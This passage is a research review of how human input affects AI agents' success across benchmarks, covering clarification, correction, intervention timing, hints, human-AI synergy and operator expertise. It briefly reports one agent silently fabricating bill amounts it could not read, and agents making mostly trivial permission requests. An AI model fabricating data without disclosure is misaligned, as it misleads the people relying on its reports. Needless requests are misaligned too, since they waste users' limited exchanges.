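Control's perfect safety score partly reflects the scoring rule, which gave control an advantage. The benchmark counts a protected action as safe only if a person approved it through the control channel, so an agent without that channel could score as safe only by not taking the action. A safe agent may also fail the task. For example, a customer's veto stops the wrong booking but doesn't tell the agent which flight to choose. When Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for these same tasks, control alone scored 38.6 out of 100, below clarification alone (42.2) and feedback alone (44.9).

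The form of help also matters for newer models. *DeskCraft* (2026) tests agents on professional desktop software. GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did best when the user gave a concrete correction that called for a local edit. They did worse when the user interrupted the work and forced them to make a new plan, and worst when they had to ask for missing information.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model, provides evidence from real people. The model's developers used agents for nearly all their work and recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Agents recovered alone in 23.0% of cases. People got the work moving again in 76.0%, mostly by adding context or clarifying requirements (35.2%) or by diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). They took over the work in only 0.7%. These figures rely on memory, and nobody reran the tasks without help, so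 some of the agents might have recovered alone given more time. Although people rarely took over, they kept much of the control, making the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods.

### Why allowing every form of help was usually no better

In five of the six HAS-BENCH groups, the best single form of input matched or beat all three together. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra forms of input bring redundant exchanges, bad timing and coordination work. Their measurements of GPT-4.1 on coding tasks support this. A model graded each exchange from 0 to 1. The agent's clarifying questions averaged 0.99, but its requests for control averaged 0.15, meaning that most sought permission for something trivial. The agent also acted on only 20% of the feedback it received.

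Needless requests use up some of the limited number of exchanges each task allows. When Wu and colleagues removed control and kept the other two forms, the partial-credit score rose from 55.4 to 66.4 on tasks with several people and from 69.8 to 74.4 on tasks with missing facts, but fell from 47.4 to 43.8 on tasks that needed permission. An approval step seems to help when a task involves risky actions and to get in the way otherwise.

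The evidence against combining channels is still weaker than the table suggests. Picking the best of three noisy results makes the single forms look better than they are. On tasks that needed permission, the difference between 100% and 97% is one task out of 35. With partial credit, all three forms together beat the best single form in four of the six groups. The combination also had the highest rescue rate when the goal changed midway, though that group has only 18 tasks. A designer who cannot predict what will go wrong might reasonably keep all three channels open and train the agent to use them sparingly.

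### Help that breaks solved tasks

Wu and colleagues also tested a more active simulated user (H4) with GPT-4.1 on coding and research. Under equal partnership, the simulated user mostly waits for the agent to ask. The H4 user also sends a prepared message at a fixed point in the conversation, which raised success from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding, but only from 66.7% to 70.0% in research.

Across both domains, the extra involvement led to success on 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership and failure on 13 that had succeeded. In research, it led to success on eight tasks that had failed and failure on seven of the 20 that had succeeded. A model reviewed the 13 new failures and classified seven of the interventions as premature, six as redundant or distracting, and none as misleading. So accurate information can still cause an agent to fail if the agent isn't ready for it or doesn't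 need it. A real helper might do less harm, because the simulated user sent its message without checking how the work was going.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple rule for when help pays overall. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, *r* the rescue rate, and *d* the share of its successes that the help breaks. Then:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

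The change is positive when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). For example, if help rescues failures at the same rate as it breaks successes, it improves results only when the agent fails more than half the time.

GPT-4.1 in HAS-BENCH is close to that example. Partnership rescued 73 of its 307 failures (24%) and broke 22 of its 90 successes (24%), which puts the threshold for a net gain at a failure rate of about 51%. The agent failed 77% of the tasks alone, so partnership rescued far more tasks than it broke. The more active help in research rescued eight of ten failures but broke seven of 20 successes, for a threshold of 30%. The failure rate without that help was 33%, just above the threshold, and the net gain was one task.

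Vasudev and colleagues tested the rule with an AI critic instead of a person. The critic watches an agent and predicts whether it will fail. It did this well, scoring 0.94 on a standard measure, which means it would rank a random failing example as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

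The interventions mostly did harm. On questions that require facts from several documents, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to at best 38.5%, and that of Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0% to at best 54.7%. The only clear gain came in a simulated household, where a warning raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot had predicted that help would raise the success rate in this setting. Intervening in the pilot rescued 12% of failing runs (*r*) and derailed 56% of successful ones (*d*), so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time on its own, and the agent failed 89% of the time.

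This critic is a poor stand-in for an expert because its standard warning is only a notice that failure is likely. Someone who can explain the mistake should rescue far more than 12% of failures. However, explanation alone did not make intervention safe, and how an agent reacts to correction can matter as much as whether it needs correction. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B recovered a little, but MiniMax-M2.1 dropped from 36.7% to 24.7%.

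### When to step in

Nearly all the harm that Vasudev and colleagues observed came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Undoing a correct answer often made the agent abandon it and start searching for another. Qwen-3-8B scored 53% when the critic could intervene only after the fifth step, compared with 51% at the critic's usual setting and 57% without the critic.

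Waiting also gives the agent a chance to correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 1,403 errors in agents' work on computers and websites and warns that outside help can interrupt an agent that is already recovering. People seem to allow for this better than models do. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compares how people and models help a student solve brain teasers. People stepped in 74% of the time, on average about three-quarters of the way through. Models stepped in 94% of the time, about a quarter of the way through. On the six questions that the student would have solved unaided, models intervened 72% of the time and people 37%. A model that plays the human in an experiment may therefore interrupt more than a person would.

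Waiting too long before getting help can also make an agent fail. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent crafts objects in a game-like world, and a limit controls how long it continues alone before an expert helps. On a complex task, making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from 1 to 3 cut the expert's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. Above 3, the success rate dropped sharply. By then the agent could have made a mistake that no later correction would fix, such as using up materials it needed.

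Early help can also work very well. In *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025), ten young data scientists guided agents that were writing software to produce scientific documents. Each run lasted an hour, and the score measured how closely the documents resembled real ones.

| Division of the hour | Average score |
|---|---|
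| Agents alone throughout | 36.8 |
| Human guidance for 30 minutes, then agents alone | 42.3 |
| Human guidance for 50 minutes, then agents alone | 46.9 |
| Human guidance throughout | 33.5 |

With only three runs of each kind, the order of the two mixed arrangements could easily be due to chance. But constant guidance scored lowest, even though it used the most human time. The participants helped by supplying facts about the working environment, such as where to find databases and passwords, and by making vague goals precise. Mistaken early advice did harm because its errors carried into later work and grew.

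The critic's early warnings and the data scientists' early guidance differ in content as well as source. A warning at the first step casts doubt on work that may be correct, while a password or a clearer goal gives the agent something it would otherwise have to guess. These results are consistent with a rule of giving facts and goals early and holding corrections until the agent makes an error, provided it has not yet done anything irreversible. None of these experiments tested that rule directly.

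### When a hint is part of the answer

Hints produce some of the largest gains, but these gains are also the hardest to interpret. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents Trainee-Bench, which casts an agent as an office intern who has to read manuals and ask colleagues for clues missing from its instructions. On a selection of hard tasks, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 alone and 0.83 with increasingly detailed human hints. Repeated self-improvement, in which the agent draws lessons from its own attempts, added only 0.04. These scores measure the share of checkpoints passed, not the share of tasks completed.

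In one task, the agent studies maps of where potential customers live and chooses advertising channels within a budget. Without help, it scored 0.31. When Fu and colleagues gave it the correct population figures, which it had been misreading from the maps, it scored 0.62. They also tested telling it to treat the choice as a knapsack problem, the standard problem of picking the most valuable items that fit within a limit. With that hint alone it scored 0.85, and with both hints it scored 1.00.

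Trainee-Bench generates its tasks from templates with random details, which suggests distinguishing the two hints by whether they would still help if those details changed. The knapsack advice would still help with a different city, customers and budget, so it is guidance about method. The population figures would be useless in another city. Reading them from the maps was part of the agent's job, so the resulting score includes work that the person did, as in CowPilot.

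This test needs an exception for facts that even a highly skilled agent could not find on its own. A customer's preferred cabin, for example, is specific to one booking, but supplying it is ordinary clarification. Whether a hint gives away part of the answer therefore depends on what the task expects the agent to work out. *AI Assistants Overassist* grades each message by how directly it discloses the solution, and researchers testing human-assisted agents could report such grades alongside success rates.

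The guidance about method also had limits. Given only the knapsack advice, the agent applied the right method to the wrong figures, and its final plan was wrong despite the score of 0.85. A person who checked only the method might have approved the plan.

The comparison with self-improvement also favours the person, who already knew the solution and could tailor each hint to the task, while the agent's own lessons had to carry over to new data. In a related test over two simulated workdays, Fu and colleagues told agents which checkpoints they had missed on the first day and let them apply their lessons to similar tasks on the second. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on hard tasks but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 on easy ones. It often failed at a different point on the second day, so the lessons were irrelevant or misleading. An agent's own lessons can evidently do the same kind of harm as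 a badly timed message from a person.

On a second hard task, planning a team event, hints helped only up to a point. The agent scored 0.17 alone because it chose an invalid date. Giving it the valid dates and the data files raised the score to 0.72. Fu and colleagues then explained which data to use and, after that, the whole strategy for finding the best plan, but the score stayed at 0.72 both times. The agent had the full strategy but still could not calculate distances and totals accurately. More advice could not fix that, but a person who did the calculations, or a program that checked them, might have.

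## How the value of human guidance changes as agents improve

Researchers measure the gain from human help against the agent's score when it works alone, and those scores keep rising. A person who helped GPT-4o succeed in 2024 might have nothing to add to an agent from late 2026, or might make it perform worse. Most of the experiments described so far compare a person and an agent working together only with the agent alone, so they cannot fully test the common claim that the pair beats either one alone.

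### Beating the agent, or beating the better of the two

Suppose an agent completes 50% of some tasks alone, a person completes 80%, and the two together complete 70%. The person's help closes two-thirds of the agent's gap to human performance, but the person would complete more tasks without the agent. If the solo scores are swapped, so that the agent completes 80% and the person 50%, and the pair still completes 70%, the agent looks useful because the pair beats the person by 20 points, but the agent would do better alone. Researchers say that AI *augments* a person when the pair outperforms the person alone, and they use *synergy* only when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

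*AutoPenBench* did not test people working alone, so it cannot show synergy. CowPilot did, and its human-agent pair scored slightly higher than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes. Each is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, which puts results from different tasks on one scale. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

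| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but no better than whichever of the two was better alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The estimated gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

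The relative strength of the person and the AI mattered more. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The same researchers then had participants identify birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

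A person and an AI together can beat the better of the two only if the person chooses well when they disagree. If their mistakes were independent, they would have disagreed on about 36% of the birds, and people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of those cases. Always trusting themselves would have been right in only 61%. Under the same assumption, they would have disagreed on about 48% of the hotel reviews. People must have chosen correctly in about 60% of those cases, while always trusting the AI would have been right in 69%.

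In radiology or bail decisions, a few errors are extremely harmful, so it may be worth including a person who prevents them even if overall accuracy drops slightly.

This evidence predates current agents and concerns a different division of work. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is roughly the reverse of how a human-assisted agent works. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance.

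*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone, or 0.20 below with outliers removed. So newer AI has not changed the overall pattern, although the analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models that are now old.

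The clear gain of 0.46 that the 2024 data showed for people who were stronger than the AI does not seem to have carried over to generative AI. In the new data, pairs beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the better of the two, but not when the person was. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the agent experiments, where a person was most useful for the particular thing the agent lacked.

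### What the 68.7% figure measures

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared people and agents on the same 16 office tasks. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included matching invoices, writing a job description and designing a company's web page. The team hired three qualified freelancers for each task and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, each using a different model.

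The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', but on tasks that both completed, the agents needed 88.3% less time. A freelancer charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. The paper also gives 96.6% as the upper end of the agents' speed advantage, but that figure is based on the number of actions. A person's typing and clicking is recorded as many more actions than an agent's commands, so the time saved is the better measure.

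Some of the failures were hard to notice. One agent could not read the amounts on photographed bills, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

The paper's best-known number about teamwork, 68.7%, is how much faster a human-agent team completed one data-analysis task than a person working alone, not the team's lead over an autonomous agent. Manus had failed the task on its own because it could not get through the folders to the files it needed. A person then fetched the files, and Manus produced a correct spreadsheet. This single demonstration shows that a person can rescue a failed task, but not how often such rescues work or how often such teams succeed.

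How much work people handed over also affected their speed. About a quarter of the freelancers chose to use AI tools. Those who used them for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than freelancers who used none, while those who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The slower group was apparently only about three people, and they may have been less skilled to begin with.

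### Three kinds of agent

Guidance should help least when an agent is too weak to use it or stronger than the person giving it, and most somewhere in between. To see why, suppose a task has ten steps, the agent must get all of them right, and a person's advice guarantees success on one.

| Agent | Success rate on each step | Task success alone | With one step guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 70% on all ten | 3% | 4% |
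| Good, with one bottleneck | 98% on nine, 10% on one | 8% | 83% |
| Strong throughout | 99% on all ten | 90% | 91% |

The same amount of help adds one point for the weak agent, 75 for the agent with a bottleneck, and one for the strong agent. These are best-case figures, because the model assumes that the advice always works and never does harm. If the person also caused one in a hundred of the strong agent's runs to fail, that agent's gain would disappear.

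**Some agents are too weak to use advice.** Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent a description of how people had done the data-analysis task, but it still got stuck in the folders. It seems to have had the instructions it needed but been unable to carry them out, which would explain why fetching the files for it worked when instructions didn't. The small Llama agent in HAS-BENCH gained nothing from human input either. An agent's weakness reduces the value of clarification and feedback much more than the value of human control, because a person can still take over, as CowPilot's users did.

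Advice can turn failure into success when an agent has the ability a task needs but goes about it the wrong way. In the photographed-bills task, once Wang and colleagues supplied the human workflow, the agent opened the bills one by one, copied the amounts and completed the spreadsheet correctly. GPT-4o had a similar problem on the realistic tasks in *AutoPenBench*. Pass-or-fail scoring makes such gains look dramatic, because an agent that gets nine out of ten steps right scores zero until someone fixes the tenth. The gains can be short-lived, because the advice becomes redundant once a newer agent picks the right approach without prompting.

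The clearest examples of an agent stronger than its adviser come from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of computing on average. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model mostly received a single prompt. The manuscripts address open research problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. Since these problems had no known solutions, nobody could have used one to correct the model's course.

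International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them contained a useful hint. The release contains one family of results for about every eleven problems posed. The model presumably failed on many of the other problems, and an expert's suggestion might have helped it solve some of them, but OpenAI has not reported testing this.

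Most of the known human contributions were editing and review after the model had produced its results, rather than guidance during the task. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, researchers organised the manuscripts and their documentation, and specialists must still verify the reasoning, significance and novelty of each one. The Free Press Journal reports that a person edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, to make it easier to read.

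Experts using a less capable model can still contribute during the work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions that Meta's Muse Spark, used through an ordinary chat window, helped mathematicians solve five open problems. This looks like the middle case, but a proper test would also run Muse Spark alone on the same problems.

A person can still catch a mistake in work they could never have produced. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a weaker mathematician can be a useful reviewer for a stronger agent. The October release needed such checks. Techno-Science reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In terms of the bird experiment, a person's usefulness depends on how well they choose when they disagree with the machine, and that can be better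 than their solo score suggests.

In mathematics, however, machines are also taking over much of the checking. About 42% of the main results in the release came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Translating proofs into Lean used to be slow, but Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a team of about 1,000 Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version. People still have to judge whether a theorem is new or worth proving, which Lean can't check.

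### How fast solo results move

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Most of the projects were bought from the professionals who had done them, and half of the 240 took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

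In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for its immediate predecessor and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A rise like this can shrink the value of help even if the help stays equally good, because any helper then has fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. GPT-4.1's partner in HAS-BENCH turned about 24% of failures into successes and about 24% of successes into failures. If a helper on the Remote Labor Index did the same, then by the rule from Vasudev and colleagues, guidance would add about 23 percentage points for an agent that succeeds alone 2.5% of the time, but only about 4 for one that succeeds 41.3% of the time. Above 50%, it would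 lower the success rate. These rates come from a different benchmark and a simulated user, and a professional designer might do far better.

Some of the progress comes from how agents are set up rather than from better models. For the tests of Claude Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the finished files, compares them with the client's brief and sends the work back until it meets the critic's standards. The Center found that this feedback, which is the kind a human reviewer would give, improved results. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested mostly did harm, but it interrupted unfinished work with only a warning, while this one reviews a complete draft.

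People still judge such work better than models do. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human ratings of earlier models, but it graded two newer models more leniently than people did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and it passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. A reviewer has to open the 3D file to notice this. Human correction probably keeps its value longest in work like this, where good checking requires skills that agents still lack.

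The agents' progress is also uneven. On many programming benchmarks, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on these projects. Models still could not complete some projects that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, yet they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The same agent can therefore be too weak to use advice on one part of a job and better than its adviser on the next. An operator who has learned to trust an agent with one kind of work cannot assume much about how well it will do another.

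### Information that only people have

The argument so far has mostly been about correction, and the value of clarification may change differently as agents improve. A more capable agent is better at working out what follows from the information it has. But if a customer would be happy with only one of two flights and nothing in the records suggests which, the agent can't work out which one to book, however capable it is.

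In that situation, clarification becomes more valuable as the agent improves. Suppose the two flights are equally likely to be the right one. An agent that handles the rest of the task correctly 60% of the time will succeed 30% of the time if it guesses the flight and 60% if it asks. For an agent that handles the rest correctly 95% of the time, those rates are 47.5% and 95%. Asking adds 30 percentage points for the weaker agent and 47.5 for the stronger one. Correction becomes less valuable as the agent improves, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes.

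The Remote Labor Index does not test this. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required human interaction. The professional who had done each job supplied the brief and files so that the agent would have everything it needed. The rise to 41.3% is therefore progress on work with complete instructions. In more than half of HAS-BENCH tasks, by contrast, the main difficulty was a fact or requirement the user had not stated.

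The need for clarification is also likely to shrink. Much information that seems private is written down somewhere. An agent with access to a customer's past bookings may find that the customer always takes the earlier flight, and a more capable agent will be better at spotting this. If past bookings let the stronger agent in the example guess correctly 90% of the time, asking adds only 9.5 points. Customers can also put their preferences in the first message.

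Neither route covers everything. People often can't list in advance every detail that will matter, and some don't know what they want until they see a draft. A customer may have changed their mind since the last booking, and only the customer can tell the agent that.

The argument also depends on the agent asking for help. In *DeskCraft*, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did worst when they had to request missing information, which is the kind of help most likely to stay valuable as agents improve.

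## Whether the person knows enough to help

Guidance helps an agent only if the operator can answer its questions and give it the right corrections. The operator must be able to see that something is wrong, know the remedy, state it in a form the agent can use, and be available before the damage is done. If each of these four conditions is met 80% of the time when the earlier ones are met, the operator gives usable help in only 41% (0.8⁴) of the cases that need it. The rescue rate will be lower still if the agent ignores some of that help.

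The premises also call for different kinds of knowledge. Domain knowledge, such as how a penetration test proceeds or which fares allow changes, lets an operator recognise and fix a mistake in the work. An operator who knows the agent's habits, such as a tendency to invent figures it can't read, knows where to look for mistakes, though this knowledge may go out of date with the next model. Users also know what they want. Even a traveller who has never heard of fare classes knows which day they need to arrive. This is the only kind of knowledge that a designer can usually take for granted.

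Even this fails when users haven't formed a preference yet, or when an employee takes over a chat and the agent doesn't pass on what the customer wants.

### Whether operators notice mistakes

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company guide the same agent through a data-science assignment that the company had used in hiring. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. The researchers used participants' ratings of their own experience to class eight as experts and twelve as novices.

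The assignment's data do not record who left, so the agent has to build a stand-in for leaving. By default, it uses the same measurements that the model then uses to predict the stand-in. The model's measured accuracy is 90% or more, but this figure is meaningless because the inputs already contained the answer.

Fifteen participants produced a model, and eleven of the models had this flaw. None of those eleven participants noticed it, though four were experts. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists. The study is too small to show how much expertise helps, but it shows that experts can miss a serious mistake in work that looks finished.

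Experts did understand their work better. When the researchers asked about the data and the model afterwards, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the whole job to several sub-agents and ran out of time before reading the result. Eight of the 20 participants couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, although this was in the written brief.

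Understanding also took time. The seven participants who understood most had completed 30% of the assignment on average, compared with 76% for the others. An operator may know enough to check the agent but lack the time. The original assignment allowed several days, so the 30-minute limit probably exaggerated this trade-off.

Some of the difficulty is unrelated to agents. Participants also reviewed a faulty analysis without any AI. Seventy percent noticed that it wrongly left out people who didn't use the product under study, but nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative correlation when the numbers showed almost no correlation. Finding that error requires comparing a claim with its evidence, which is also much of the work of checking an agent's report.

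An operator who spots a problem still needs to know a better approach. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which teams worked with AI agents. The teams reported that agents sped up the programming, but people made the decisions that determined the results. Agents often proposed elaborate data preparation that lowered the scores, while ideas based on knowledge of the field raised them. These accounts come from the participants themselves, who may give people too much credit.

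*Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) tests agents that can send a question to an outside expert. The agents consistently did better with stronger experts. A pool of 20 PhD-level human participants gave the best results overall, though their advantage was smaller on a broad multiple-choice exam.

### How experiments supply the knowledge

The best-known result for human-assisted agents comes from *AutoPenBench*, in which Gioacchini and colleagues do not describe the operator's skill. Their appendix prints the log of one assisted run, but the agent also solved that task alone, so the log doesn't show what help an agent needs on a task it would otherwise fail. They still suggest that human-AI collaboration could automate penetration tests with "minimum domain knowledge requirements", but their experiment cannot support this because they did not compare novices with experts. The later conference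 version assumes an operator who knows the vulnerabilities, which suggests that the operator needs more than minimal knowledge.

Many other benchmarks replace the person with a simulated user whose instructions contain the answers, and who replies at once and never gives up. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much easier this makes the agent's job. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark described earlier, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. GPT-5.2 was the agent in both cases.

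The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the user than with people. These models tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while people often gave a little at a time. About 29% of human messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were also less polite and more willing to complain. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and trying to fix one simulated user with better instructions made it less realistic overall.

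The participants were also playing a role, with written instructions that described the customer's goal. A real customer might lack that knowledge, so the true gap could be larger.

Participants' judgments of the outcome also often differed from the benchmark's scores. Participants counted as successes 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. Zhou and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which requires an exact match with one final state of the database. Some participants may also have missed real errors, since a customer can't easily check what the agent changed.

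*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users both understated and overstated an agent's success with real people. The study tested GPT-4o as a shop's agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks that it had passed in three runs out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The first difference may be partly luck, because an agent with a true success rate of 30.8% would still fail five runs in a row 16% of the time. Luck explains the second less convincingly, because the agent's average across all the shop tasks was about 68%.

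How people write also affected how often the agent succeeded. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points. All participants had instructions for the same set of tasks, so a person can have the right information and still struggle to convey it to an agent.

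### When people know the answer but don't pass it on

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the third premise, that the operator can state the remedy usefully, on its own. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete or outdated records. The operator holds the missing facts, for example that vehicle 1 must be back at 10:00 instead of 11:40. The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan and can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it. Operators answer only specific questions, so the agent learns nothing by asking whether there are any other constraints.

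Each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, so a program can calculate how much each fact matters. A plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact *h* is its regret, where *x* ranges over all possible plans:

regret(*h*) = min over *x* of max(loss of *x* without *h*, loss of *x* with *h*)

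Regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know whether a fact holds. For an agent that knows only the records, vehicle 1's earlier return has a regret of 0.353, so not asking about it could lead to a loss of about 35%. A similar fact about vehicle 2 has a regret of zero, because the same plan is best either way. Ask2Decide includes many facts that resemble important ones but don't change the best plan, to test whether agents can tell which facts matter.

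Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They were not experts in every field, so to stand in for an expert's knowledge, Tang and colleagues gave them the missing facts, an automatic check of each plan, and an optional helper that pointed to the fact a question was about. This ensured that participants could see a mistake and look up how to fix it.

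Even so, after a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. They often told the agent only that the plan was wrong. A simulated user that Tang and colleagues had not calibrated on human behaviour left the fact out of 7% of these replies. The rule about answering only specific questions may have encouraged some of the human omissions, although the simulated user had the same rule.

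The omissions did surprisingly little harm. With human operators, the share of unworkable plans fell from 32.9% of first plans to 7.6% of final plans, close to the 6.1% with the simulated user. Even a rejection without an explanation at least prompts the agent to look for something that has changed. Unlike the mid-task warnings that Vasudev and colleagues tested, these rejections came after a complete plan and were based on a reliable check, which most real operators lack.

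Tang and colleagues then built a simulated operator that imitates the human replies, including their omissions, and used it to test four models on all 43 tasks. The last two columns show how much each agent learned before its first plan.

| Agent | Questions per task | First plans that were unworkable | Facts that mattered, learned | Look-alikes, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
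| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. A knowledgeable operator is of limited use to an agent that asks about the wrong facts. The agents that regularly asked questions learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than look-alike facts that didn't. On 17 larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes.

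### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Unlike the operators in these experiments, who had agreed to take part and had a fixed task, ordinary users choose their own tasks and can give up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of how their expertise matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

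Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. It considered how precise the user's directions were, what they asked it to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. By this standard, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at a bookkeeping script if they specify exactly which rules it must enforce. Claude also judged whether the session succeeded. A verified success also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

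| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

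These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate users in software jobs from the rest. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the problem may be nearly as useful as mastery. Occupation mattered little, as people in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%.

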